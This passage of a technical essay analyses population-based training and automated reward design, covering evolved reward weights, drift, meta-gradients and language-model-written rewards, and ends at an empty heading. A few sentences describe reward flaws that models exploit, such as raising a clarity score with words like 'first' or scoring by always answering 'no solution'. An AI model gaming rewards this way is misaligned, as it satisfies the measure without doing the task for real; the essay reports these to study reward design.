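A defender of PBT could accept these points and still argue that designers make fewer mistakes when they specify an outcome than when they set shaping weights. Everyone agrees on what it means to win at Capture the Flag, but nobody knows the right values for 13 event weights. A person who chose those weights by hand would also be trying to raise the win rate, so they could overlook the same concerns that the win rate omits.

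The usual alternative to evolving reward weights is to tune them by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers who had trained driving agents how they designed their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 92% of 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners did the same, and then tested how well the method works.

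Booth and colleagues used a version of Singh and colleagues' hungry-thirsty world in which an agent tries to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. As before, a thirsty agent cannot eat, and a reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They tried nine values for each number, removed combinations that were obviously wrong, and trained ten agents on each of the remaining 5,196 rewards. They then repeated the experiment with one learning setting changed.

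Rewards that were good with one discount factor or learning rate were hardly more likely than others to be good with another. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, so the two rankings agreed on which of two rewards was better only about 54% of the time. It was 0.11 when the learning rate changed. In one extreme case, keeping the same reward but lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 increased the time that agents spent not hungry about sevenfold.

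Next, 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning had an hour each to design a reward and choose an algorithm and its settings. For 53% of them, the best policy under their reward was not the best policy for the task in at least one layout. Most of the rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but many failed when they were in opposite ones. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that hunger is less bad without thirst. An agent that maximises this reward stays at the water and drinks forever. The grid had only 16 or 36 squares, and every available algorithm could have learned from the plain measure of success, yet 97% of participants added shaping rewards.

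Booth and colleagues also report that, of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted their reward to one learning algorithm at the expense of others. The definition is broad, because it counts anyone who had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than the final one under any of three standard algorithms. Participants could earn a bonus for how well their own agent performed with their own algorithm, so it was sensible to choose a reward that suited it, and this result is less worrying than the 53% figure.

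If the best reward depends this strongly on the learning settings, it makes sense to search for both together, as PBT does and as Booth and colleagues suggest. But evolved weights may then suit only the learner they evolved with, so someone who reuses a finished agent's reward table with another algorithm or discount factor should not expect it to work.

The study provides less evidence about the outer objective. Booth and colleagues could tell good rewards from bad ones because they had an undisputed measure of success, the number of steps without hunger. They acknowledge that such a measure is hard to specify in many settings. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that any reward a designer writes down is only evidence of what the designer wants, because the designer had particular situations in mind and the agent will meet others. The same argument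 applies to an outer objective. For example, the Capture the Flag agents maximised their chance of winning on constantly changing maps, and two professional testers beat them by studying their routes on one map.

So the reply is strongest for games, where the rules already define success. A household robot has no equivalent of winning. Its designers might start with the number of tasks it finishes, then subtract something for breakages, noise and getting in people's way. They would then have to decide how much each counts. PBT could not choose those weights for them, because it would need another measure of success to compare the results.

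## Telling selection from chance in evolved weights

A reward weight can rise during training without helping agents win. In Jaderberg and colleagues' PBT procedure, a losing agent copies the winner's policy, reward weights and learning settings together, whichever of them made the difference. In Capture the Flag, the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both roughly doubled, but that alone does not show that the increases helped agents win.

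At least four histories can produce the same rising curve:

| Cause | What happened | What repeated runs would show |
|---|---|---|
| The weight helped | Agents with a larger weight learned to win more often, so others copied them | A rise in most runs |
| Hitchhiking | An agent won for some other reason and happened to have a large weight | A rise in some runs, a fall in others |
| Drift | Random mutations and lucky copies added up | A rise in some runs, a fall in others |
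| An early win among starting values | The agent that took over the population at the start had drawn a large weight | An early jump, in a direction that varies between runs |

Hitchhiking gets its name from genetics, where a useless gene variant can spread because it sits next to a useful one on the same chromosome. Similarly, a reward weight can spread because it is tied to its agent's successful policy.

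### What the Price equation separates

George Price published an equation in 1970 that splits any change in a population's average trait into two parts. For PBT, these are a copying part and a mutation part. Suppose there are $N$ agents and agent $i$ has weight $w_i$. After a round of copying, $n_i$ agents descend from agent $i$, counting the agent itself if it survives. Let $\delta_i$ be the average change that mutation makes to the weight in those $n_i$ agents. The new average weight is then $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i(w_i+\delta_i)$, and subtracting the old average gives

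$$\Delta\bar w=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (n_i-1)\,w_i}_{\text{copying}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i\,\delta_i}_{\text{mutation}}$$

The population stays the same size, so $n_i$ averages 1 and the copying part equals the covariance between $n_i$ and $w_i$. It is positive when agents with larger weights leave more copies.

For example, four agents might have weights on tagging of 1, 2, 3 and 6, with an average of 3. The agent with weight 1 copies the agent with weight 6, and mutation then lowers the copy's weight to 4.8. Copying contributes $(6-1)/4=1.25$ to the change in the average and mutation contributes $-1.2/4=-0.3$, so the average rises by 0.95, to 3.95.

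Nothing in this arithmetic depends on why the agent with weight 6 won. It may have won because a large reward for tagging taught it to tag well, or because it stumbled on a good route to the flag. To separate these, suppose that an agent's skill is $q_i=s_i+b\,w_i$, where $b$ is the effect of the weight and $s_i$ is everything else that makes its policy good. Suppose also that the number of copies depends on skill plus luck, so that $n_i=1+k(q_i-\bar q)+e_i$. The copying part then has three terms:

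$$\operatorname{Cov}(n,w)=\underbrace{k\,b\operatorname{Var}(w)}_{\text{the weight helped}}+\underbrace{k\operatorname{Cov}(s,w)}_{\text{hitchhiking}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(e,w)}_{\text{lucky copies}}$$

Only the first term is evidence that the weight was useful. With a complete log of copies and mutations, a researcher could calculate the left-hand side exactly but not $b$, because agents inherit $s$ and $w$ together.

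The ±20% mutations in Capture the Flag leave the population's average unchanged in expectation. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) derives that selection alone moves the mean in a mathematical model of PBT where mutations average zero. A lasting change in a real population's mean does not necessarily reflect a useful weight, however, because copying can spread a random difference created by mutation through the population by luck.

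### How far a useless weight would move

Jaderberg and colleagues don't report how far a weight with no effect on winning would have moved, so the figures below are calculated from their settings.

An agent has at most about 450 opportunities to copy and mutate, which at a 5% mutation rate means about 22 changes to each weight. An increase adds $\ln 1.2=0.182$ to the logarithm of the weight, and a decrease subtracts $0.223$. Over 450 rounds, the logarithm therefore has

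$$\text{mean}=22.5\times\frac{0.182-0.223}{2}\approx-0.46,\qquad \text{standard deviation}\approx\sqrt{22.5\times0.0415}\approx0.97$$

The typical weight ends at $e^{-0.46}$, or 0.63 times its starting value. In about two-thirds of lineages, the weight ends within one standard deviation of that, between 0.24 and 1.66 times its starting value. In roughly one lineage in nine, the weight at least doubles.

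| Mutation rounds | Expected changes per weight | Typical final size | Middle two-thirds | At least doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 22.5 | 0.63 | 0.24 to 1.66 | 11% |
| 225 | 11.3 | 0.79 | 0.40 to 1.57 | 8% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.57 to 1.42 | 3% |

The calculation assumes that the weight has no effect on success, increases and decreases are equally likely, and weights mutate independently. The top row also assumes that the lineage mutates at every opportunity. Real lineages probably mutated fewer times, because a strong agent rarely meets another agent it should copy. They could have mutated more times only if agents sometimes copied others still in burn-in, which the preprint doesn't rule out.

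With an 11% chance of doubling for each of the 13 weights, one or two would be expected to double even if none of them mattered, and the chance that at least two do is about 44%. The paper plots three of the 13, two of which doubled. Without knowing how the researchers chose those three or what happened to the other ten, a reader can't treat the two increases as surprising.

The ratio of two weights is usually more informative than either weight alone, but it drifts even more because both weights drift. After 450 rounds, the standard deviation of the log ratio is $\sqrt2\times0.97\approx1.37$, so a ratio of two useless weights has about a 30% chance of having at least doubled and the same chance of having at least halved.

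This doesn't show that drift caused the changes in Capture the Flag. A useful weight could easily have doubled too, and the heavier penalty for conceding fits the return of home-base defence late in training. But that fit is weak evidence of selection, because the opposite result could also have been explained plausibly. If the penalty had halved, someone might have said that the agents had learned to defend and no longer needed such a large penalty.

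### Thirty agents are not thirty samples

Copying between agents would make all 30 end with similar weights even if the weights had no effect. A plot showing this similarity is therefore weaker evidence of selection than 30 independent searches reaching the same answer would be.

If agents copy one another at random, the Moran model, a standard model from population genetics, gives the expected number of copies since all $N$ agents last had a common ancestor as $(N-1)^2$. For 30 agents this is 841 copies across the population, or about 28 in each agent's lineage. In a lineage of 450 steps, all 30 agents would therefore share the first 94% of their history, and each weight would have mutated only once or twice in each lineage since then. Selection further shortens the part they don't share, because the winners leave more copies.

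The final weights of one population are therefore close to a single sample, and the spread between its agents is a poor guide to how differently another run might have turned out. To estimate that, independent runs help much more than adding agents to the plot.

Shared ancestry also magnifies the effect of luck in the starting weights. Jaderberg and colleagues drew these weights between 0.1 and 10. A weight would need 26 increases in a row to climb from one end of that range to the other, more than the total number of changes expected during training. The average starting weight is 2.15, since the large draws pull it up. If one agent's descendants take over early for reasons unrelated to its weight on tagging, there is an 18% chance that the agent drew a weight more than twice the average and a 52% chance that it drew less than half. So even without mutation, the takeover has about a 70%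 chance of changing the population's mean weight by at least a factor of two.

That matters most for the large early reward for picking up the flag, which probably came from the starting draws. The reward may have helped agents learn faster, leading others to copy them, or the first agent to find the flag reliably may have drawn a large pick-up reward by chance. A single run isn't enough to tell which happened. The later doublings came after the initial selection among agents, so they depend less on the starting draws and more on mutation and copying.

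### Three runs of simulated football

Liu and colleagues repeated one football experiment with three random seeds to find out which evolved settings mattered. They reasoned that a setting with little effect on performance would evolve differently from run to run, because other settings would drive selection. The entropy cost evolved consistently, as did the learning rate of the critic, the network that estimates future returns. The learning rate of the policy network evolved less consistently, so they concluded that performance was less sensitive to it.

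Their analysis doesn't mention any specific reward weight, so it doesn't show whether, in a new run, the reward for approaching the ball would fall again or the penalty for conceding would again shrink and then recover.

The reasoning is sound, because drift and hitchhiking should go in different directions in independent runs. But there were only three runs, and Football used the same ±20% mutations as Capture the Flag, which typically shrink a useless setting. If a run lasts 80 billion steps and agents mutate at every opportunity, a useless setting ends lower about 68% of the time. It would fall in all three runs about 31% of the time, but rise in all three only 3% of the time. The critic's learning rate tended to fall, so agreement on direction alone would be weak evidence of selection. Curves that also match in timing and shape are harder to explain by chance.

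Differences in weights between runs can also mislead. One run might double all the reward weights and another might halve them without changing which behavior earns the agents the most reward. Each weight would then look unimportant, even if the ratios between them were crucial. Replications should therefore compare the ratios, and in football they should compare them together with the discount factors.

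Football has one advantage over Capture the Flag here because it uses crossover. A particular weight stays with a particular policy through one copy with probability ½, and through five copies with probability 1 in 32. This steadily reduces the $\operatorname{Cov}(s,w)$ term in the decomposition above, so hitchhiking should be weaker. A weight can still spread with a lucky policy for a few copies before the two separate.

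### Weights that pay off soon

Even a change that repeats in every run may not help the agents in the long term, because PBT is greedy and selects for short-term results. In Capture the Flag, the burn-in of 1,000 games was about 0.2% of training. A reward for picking up flags might improve an agent's results within that time, while a penalty for conceding might help only much later, once opponents have learned to attack. Jaderberg and colleagues list this greediness among their method's limitations, along with the difficulty of keeping a population diverse.

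Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, measured the cost of greediness on five simulated bodies that learn to move. They trained 32 agents with PPO and let PBT change the learning rate and the entropy cost every million steps. For comparison, they ran random search, also with 32 agents. The scores are averages over the middle half of seven runs:

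| Body | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 |

After 50 million steps, PBT was ahead on three of the five bodies and close behind on a fourth. After a billion steps, it trailed on four of them and had barely improved on Walker2D.

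Doulazmi and colleagues trace this partly to the learning rate. Lowering it usually brings a quick gain, because the agent makes smaller changes and refines what it already does. Agents with low learning rates therefore win the next comparison, and others copy them. The population then explores less and is less likely to find better behavior, which makes low learning rates look better still. In one Humanoid run, PBT stopped improving after only 340 million steps. The task has many local optima, such as running on one leg.

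A plot of that learning rate would show a steady, repeatable fall. Selection caused the fall, even though it was bad for the agents. The same could happen to a reward weight. Agents given a large reward for a simple skill might keep winning short comparisons, while that reward prevents the population from learning a better strategy. The experiment didn't evolve rewards, so how often this happens with reward weights is unknown.

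Their remedy divides the population into four groups of eight, which update every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. A weak agent can also copy from a better agent in another group. If the better agent's group updates more often, the weak agent copies only its policy and takes its settings from the best agent in its own group. If the better agent's group updates less often, the weak agent copies both policy and settings. This version beat ordinary PBT on all five bodies, scoring 9,545 against 3,870 on Walker2D after a billion steps.

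The researchers also tested a version that always copied the settings along with the policy, and it did worse. This suggests that settings that hitchhike with a successful policy can harm the agents that receive them. The agent with the best current policy may not have the best settings for further training.

### Gains from copying alone

Agents can improve after copying even when the settings they copy are no better than their own. Doulazmi and colleagues tested this by giving all 32 agents the same fixed default settings and letting them copy only policies. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, this still beat 32 agents that trained separately. Since the settings were identical, the gain must have come from spreading the results of lucky exploration. Allowing PBT to change the settings as well made performance worse on both. Doulazmi and colleagues conclude that a considerable share of the benefit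 of population methods comes from luck in exploration, and call for a closer study of where the gains originate.

Researchers could easily adapt this into a test for reward weights by giving each agent a few inert weights, which it copies and mutates like the others but which have no effect on its reward. If a lucky agent took over, its inert weights would spread with it. Their movements would therefore show how much change drift and hitchhiking produce under that population's actual pattern of wins and copies. A real weight would have to move further or more consistently than the inert ones to count as evidence of selection. The test would take almost no extra computation, and it would replace the least certain assumption in the calculation above, the number of mutation rounds, with an observed baseline.

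Copying isn't always the source of the gain either. The eight PPO learners in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, which copied networks but never changed settings, trained on tasks that kept changing. They beat ordinary PPO on two classic control problems, Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) and MountainCar (driving a weak car up a hill). A single learner given only an eighth of the usual updates did about as well as the population:

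| Training method | Acrobot | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, same training code | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| PPO with an eighth of the updates | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Eight learners that copy one another | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The scores measure how well agents had learned each task by the end of training on it, and the best method in the comparison scores 1. PPO gradually loses its ability to learn new tasks, and training less on each one delays that loss. Most of the population's apparent advantage on these problems therefore came from dividing the budget by eight. Copying did help on HalfCheetah, where agents need many updates. When the task change reversed the agent's actions, the population scored 0.82 and a single learner with an eighth of the updates scored 0.58.

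The same analysis contains a hint that evolving settings can help. On HalfCheetah, a version that mutated the learning rate and entropy cost as well as copying retained more of its skill on old tasks than an evolutionary method did. The evolutionary method scored 0.39 under one kind of task change and 0.25 under another, while the version with copying alone scored 0.20 and 0.09. Measuring what mutation contributes would require a comparison that holds copying and the number of updates constant. For reward weights, the closest comparison is the Capture the Flag test of Quake points against evolved weights. It kept the copying rule and the training set-up the same, but the two versions also started with different rewards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of mutating the weights.

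### When selection would find the best weights

Borghi and colleagues work out conditions under which one could trust the direction in which a weight evolves, for an idealised version of PBT with a very large population and long training between copies. In a very large population, lucky copies average out and drift disappears. With enough training between copies, the settings alone determine which policies are likely, regardless of where training started. Hitchhiking then disappears too, because an agent that copied a good policy has lost that advantage by the next comparison.

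In this limit, selection acts on an averaged fitness that depends only on the settings $h$:

$$\overline{\mathcal F}(h)=\log\int e^{\mathcal F(\theta,h)}\,\mu(\theta\mid h)\,d\theta$$

Here $\mathcal F(\theta,h)$ is the fitness of an agent with policy parameters $\theta$, and $\mu(\theta\mid h)$ is the distribution of policies that long training with setting $h$ produces. Borghi and colleagues prove that the population's mean setting gets within any chosen tolerance of the best one exponentially fast. The theorem requires a single best setting, a starting population that covers it, and sufficiently strong selection.

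Their simplest experiment resembles training with a badly chosen reward. Fitness is highest when two numbers are both zero, but training pulls them towards a different target, $h_0$, which each agent inherits and mutates. Between rounds of copying, fitness fell as training moved the numbers towards these mistaken targets. Each round then raised fitness again by favouring agents whose targets were closer to zero. After ten rounds, the values of $h_0$ clustered around zero, so selection had removed the error from the training objective. The fitness results come from a population of 100 agents. To track the distribution of $h_0$, the researchers used populations of 1,000 to 100,000, and larger populations gave less noisy distributions.

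Capture the Flag is far from these conditions. It had 30 agents, and a burn-in of 1,000 games certainly doesn't erase what a policy learned over hundreds of thousands. Researchers could get closer to these conditions by waiting longer between copies, though weak agents would then waste more training time. They could also average each agent's results over more matches. When Borghi and colleagues trained 500 networks to balance a pole on a cart, averaging fitness over more recent attempts made the comparisons steadier, and the population improved faster.

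The theorem also requires stronger selection, which is riskier in a small population. With unlimited agents, stronger selection concentrates the population on the best settings, but with 30 it lets one lineage take over sooner and spread whatever weights it happens to have.

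## Other ways to automate the choice of reward

Population-based training (PBT) is one of several ways to find the reward that works best for a particular learner. Other methods try a new reward in each training run, calculate how the reward should change, or have a language model write the reward as a program. All these methods differ in what they search, how long feedback takes, whether the reward keeps changing while the agent learns, and what a person can read at the end. PBT changes a table of weights while the agents learn and evaluates each change after a burn-in period.

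### One reward per training run

The simplest alternative is to keep the weights fixed during each training run and search for better weights across complete runs. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) did this in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* for four simulated bodies that learn to walk or stand up. The reward was a weighted sum of three or four standard components, such as speed, penalties for effort and hard impacts, and a bonus for surviving.

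The search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, so it took about ten times as long as a single run. The first sets of weights were random. When an agent finished training, the search measured its fitness across 50 attempts, usually as the distance travelled or the height reached. It then used a statistical model of all the results so far to pick the weights for the next agent.

For comparison, the researchers used the same search tool to tune learning settings, such as the learning rate, without changing the reward. With the learning algorithm SAC, tuning the reward did better on all four bodies, with a gain of 489% on the humanoid, the hardest of them. With PPO, it did better on only two.

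This is cleaner evidence that reward weights matter than the Capture the Flag and football experiments. The agents never copied one another's policies, so a useless weight could not spread by being copied along with a good policy. The best of 1,000 agents still owes its result partly to luck, but reward tuning also produced more good agents overall, which one lucky run can't explain. Each agent also trained on its weights from the beginning, so reusing them for a new agent is safer than reusing the final weights of a PBT run.

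The weights that the search found for the humanoid, with distance as the fitness, depended heavily on the learner:

| Component | Weight with SAC | Weight with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Cost of effort | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Cost of impacts | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Survival bonus | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The ratio of speed to impacts is nearly twelve times higher with SAC (2.7) than with PPO (0.23). This fits Booth and colleagues' finding that a good reward for one learner is often a poor one for another. But each column comes from a single search, so the ratios may differ only because the balance between speed and impacts doesn't matter much.

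The choice of fitness measure was a problem here too. Very few agents raised the humanoid to the 1.4 metres that counted as standing, so a pass-or-fail score would have treated sitting up and rising to one knee as equal failures. Two-team games avoid this problem because one team wins even when both are poor. Faust and colleagues used height as the fitness instead, and the agents selected for it rose to a stable position just above kneeling. When the fitness was the task's standard reward, the best SAC agent stood up fully but then kept falling over and getting up again.

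### Calculating how the reward should change

PBT and searches across runs both try new weights and then measure the results. When an agent learns by gradient steps, one can instead calculate which changes to the reward would help. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) gave an agent a second neural network that produces an extra reward from the agent's observations and actions. The policy trains on the true reward plus the extra reward, while the reward network trains to raise only the true reward.

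Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the policy and $\eta$ those of the reward network. After the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, a basic learning step is

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,(G_t+\lambda U_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

$G_t$ is the discounted true reward from step $t$ onwards, $U_t$ is the discounted extra reward over the same steps, $\lambda$ is the weight on the extra reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The last factor is the direction that makes $a_t$ more likely in $s_t$. Of all these terms, only $U_t$ depends on $\eta$, so

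$$\nabla_\eta\theta'=\alpha\lambda\,\nabla_\eta U_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

This gives the effect of the reward network on the new policy. The effect of the new policy on the expected true return $J$ is an ordinary policy gradient, and the chain rule multiplies the two:

$$\nabla_\eta J=\nabla_{\theta'}J\;\nabla_\eta\theta'$$

Researchers call this a meta-gradient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small increase in one parameter of the reward network raises a policy parameter by 0.2 times as much, and that the true return changes by 3 times any change in the policy parameter. The true return then rises by 0.6 times the original increase, so the method increases that reward parameter. In principle, measuring the new policy's true return requires fresh experience. Zheng and colleagues avoid collecting it by reusing the old episode and correcting for how much more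 or less likely each action is under the new policy.

The meta-gradient gives a separate direction of change for every reward parameter, whereas PBT uses a single fitness score to evaluate all of an agent's mutations together. Meta-gradients can therefore train rewards with far more parameters. The reward network for the two-legged body Walker2D has about 5,800, and tuning that many with random 20% mutations would be very slow.

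In the main test on five simulated bodies, agents received their true reward in a lump every 20 steps. Adding the learned reward improved PPO on four of the bodies and made it worse on the fifth, over ten runs each. On three bodies, policies trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as policies trained on both rewards. They did worse on one body and better on the other, so the network had learned much of what counts as progress. On Atari, agents with a learned reward beat a standard agent on all 15 games, but this result is less convincing because the researchers picked the best of up to 24 settings for each game and left the standard agent at its defaults.

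This method is even more short-sighted than PBT because it is based on only the next policy update, so a reward whose benefits appear many updates later gets no credit. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) therefore trained the reward network to maximise the true return over an agent's whole lifetime of many episodes. Tracing a reward's effect through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation, so they traced it through a limited number and used another network to estimate the return for the rest of the lifetime. Each lifetime starts with a new, untrained policy, and only the reward network carries over. The reward network receives the agent's whole history as input, so it can respond to what the agent has already tried.

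In one of their grid-worlds, the agent chose among three objects whose values stayed fixed for a lifetime but differed between lifetimes. Object B was never worth having, while A and C might be. The learned reward led new agents to try A and C in the first few episodes and then return to the better one. In another grid-world, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before the swap, the network began to penalise the agent's current habit, which a fixed table of weights could not do. This penalty made the agent's choices more varied and helped it adapt.

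The learned reward also worked for agents with reversed controls and for agents that used Q-learning, although the network had trained with a different algorithm. These results are more encouraging than those of Booth and colleagues, perhaps because this network can adjust its rewards to the agent's progress. But the tests used small grid-worlds. A person also can't read such a reward directly, so the researchers had to plot its output for particular sequences of actions to work out what it encouraged.

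### Rewards written as programs

These methods can add a new kind of event to the reward only if a designer includes it in the network's inputs or in the list of components. A language model can add one without this step because it can write the reward as code. The best-known early system that does this is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which uses GPT-4.

Eureka gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with the reward code left out. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and Eureka trains a policy from scratch with each one. Eureka then sends the best reward function back to GPT-4 with a summary of how each part of the reward and the task's success measure changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions. A search has five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so they tested up to 400 reward functions for each task. Without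 the detailed summaries, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

One of the published examples, for turning an object in a robot hand, ends with the line

$$\text{reward}=0.5\times\text{rotation}+0.3\times\text{distance}-0.2\times\text{spin penalty}$$

PBT could have tuned the three weights. GPT-4 also changed the formula for distance and added the penalty for spinning the object too fast.

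Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. They report that its rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 of the 29 tasks (all nine in one group and 15 of 20 in the other). The learning settings had been chosen to suit the experts' rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. However, Eureka also had an advantage, because its search could compare hundreds of rewards by the same measure that decided the final result. The researchers trained five new agents on each final reward, which reduces the effect of luck in a single run.

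Eureka improved on the experts' rewards even when it started from them. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. If so, it makes sense that in Capture the Flag people listed the events and PBT set the weights. The robot hand in DexPBT is a counterexample, because evolution barely changed the ratios its designers had written.

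As with PBT, the result depends on the measure of success. Eureka's fastest running humanoid had an awkward gait, so the researchers let a person describe in words what was wrong with it and how to change it. The resulting agent ran a little more slowly, but most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

#### Better searches

Training a policy for every candidate reward takes a lot of compute, so recent methods try to make better use of each one. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the candidates in a tree, where each new reward branches off an earlier one. The search chooses a promising branch and prompts the language model for a particular kind of change, such as adjusting the weights, adding a component or combining two good rewards. On 17 control tasks, this did better than earlier language-model methods, including Eureka.

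Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, examined a tree search of this kind and found that it wasted most of its results. Across seven tasks, 77% of its 684 candidate rewards neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt. Their system, ARBO, uses an AI agent that can look up every earlier reward, score, learning curve and error message. The agent keeps notes on what may have gone wrong and writes the next batch of rewards. A separate program trains and scores the policies, and the agent can't change the scores.

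With the same number of candidates, ARBO's success rate on ten two-handed manipulation tasks was 29.9% higher than the average of the systems it was compared with. Its score in running a simulated power grid was 192.8% higher. Because both figures are relative to an average, ARBO's lead over the best of those systems would be smaller.

Language models have also designed rewards for complete games. The system in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) turns a text description into a racing agent for Gran Turismo 7, and it produced superhuman drivers more consistently than earlier automated methods. In a smaller task from *Hyperagents* (2026), agents had to write a reward that trains a robot to raise its torso as high as possible. Rewarding height alone is a poor choice because the robot has to lower its torso into a crouch before it can jump.

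#### Code with a separate search for weights

In some systems, a language model writes the reward components and a separate search finds their weights. According to Li and colleagues, R* (2025) alternates between changing the structure of the code and searching numerically for better values. *ERFSL* (2026) writes one component per user requirement and starts with five sets of weights that put the components on a similar scale. After training on each set, a language model reads a summary of the results and suggests five adjustments. *MLREF* (2026) keeps a pool of reusable components and chooses among them partly by the weights a language model gives them and partly by a correlation score. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robots that move among people, has the language model both write the components and set their weights. The model can also write a schedule that changes a weight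 during training.

An obvious next step would be to have a language model write the reward components and let PBT adjust their weights as the agents learn. R* and ERFSL instead change the weights between training runs. With this combination, PBT would no longer depend on a list of events drawn up in advance, but it would have more weights to tune, and the humanoid footballers got worse when the number of reward components rose from four to six.

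### Learning the update rule as well

In all the methods so far, people chose the rule for updating the policy from rewards. DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, learns that rule too. A neural network receives a stretch of an agent's experience, including its rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the policy and the predictions. The agent then trains to match those targets. Some of the predictions have no preset meaning, so the system can develop its own substitute for the usual estimates of future reward.

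DiscoRL trains this network with meta-gradients over a population of agents, so that agents following the rule earn more of the true reward. A rule learned on Atari games beat all existing rules on the standard Atari benchmark. It also did well on benchmarks not used in its training.

Zheng and colleagues had already described their learned rewards as a special case of learned updates, since a reward affects an agent only by changing its policy. But a learned reward is easier to inspect, because the reward network outputs a number that shows how much it rewards an event. With DiscoRL, people can still read the task's reward, but the learned part is spread over the whole update, and there may be no second reward that the agent could be said to maximise.

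Language models can also change the learning rule during training. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Optimizers*, had an AI agent watch a single training run and rewrite the code that updates the network's parameters. On Amharic text, this reduced a small language model's error from 83.48 to 81.11 bits per sentence. The agent did not change the training objective, but the experiment shows that changes during a run no longer require a population. An agent might revise reward weights in the same way.

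### Reward weights in language-model training

Reinforcement learning for language models often combines several rewards. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that reward correct answers and the right format while penalising repetition, excessive length or unnecessary use of tools. A person or an algorithm has to set the weight of each reward and penalty.

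*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes a way to adjust the reward automatically during training. In one version of the method, a model is rewarded for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The method tracks the best trade-offs the model has reached among the three, and increases the reward when the latest checkpoint improves on them. Otherwise the reward shrinks but never reaches zero, because the researchers found that zero reward made answers longer and worse.

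The method is public and easy to inspect, but the evidence for it has limits. With one learning algorithm, training speed varied so much between runs that the researchers ran each method three times and reported the fastest run. The clarity reward only checks for explicit steps, such as the words "first" and "second", so a model can raise its score without writing more clearly. Adjusting the weights would not correct this.

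#### PBT with a fixed reward

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, applied PBT to language models but kept the reward fixed. On logic puzzles, eight copies of a small model trained in parallel, and each answer earned 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. PBT mutated settings such as the learning rate and the number of answers per puzzle. The table gives the average accuracy on test puzzles near the end of training:

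| Method | Well-tuned starting settings | Poor starting settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate runs | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Copying without mutation | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Copying and mutation | 77.6% | 76.4% |

Copying accounted for the whole gain when the starting settings were good, and for about four-fifths of it when they were poor. Several earlier PBT experiments showed the same pattern, which is a reason not to assume that evolving reward weights would add much on top of copying.

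One group of mutated settings did act somewhat like reward weights. The puzzles came in 35 families, and each family $f$ had a weight $w_f$ that set how often the model practised it. If $J_f$ is the average reward on that family, training maximises roughly

$$J=\sum_f\frac{w_f}{\sum_g w_g}\,J_f$$

Training on Sudoku twice as often therefore has about the same effect on this average as doubling the reward for a correct Sudoku, apart from the overall scale. PBT was in effect setting how much each type of puzzle counted, but it could not trade accuracy against another goal, such as length.

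In the experiment with poor starting settings, the final weights ranged from 0.14 at the 10th percentile to 5.28 at the 90th. Each mutation multiplied or divided a weight by a random factor of up to 2.5, and five or six mutations per weight would produce about the same spread by chance. The spread alone is therefore not good evidence that PBT found the most useful puzzles.

The inner and outer objectives are also much closer here than in Capture the Flag, because PBT ranked the models by their accuracy on other puzzles, using the same automatic checker that supplied the reward. This ranking could not reveal errors in the checker. Xu and colleagues found many mistakes in the original puzzles and checkers before they started. In one family, about half the puzzles had no solution because the program that generated them had an error, so a model could earn about half the points by always answering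 "no solution". In their experiments on everyday computer tasks, the two objectives differed, because the reward was the share of checks that a model passed, while PBT counted only tasks on which it passed every check.

#### What is public about the leading laboratories

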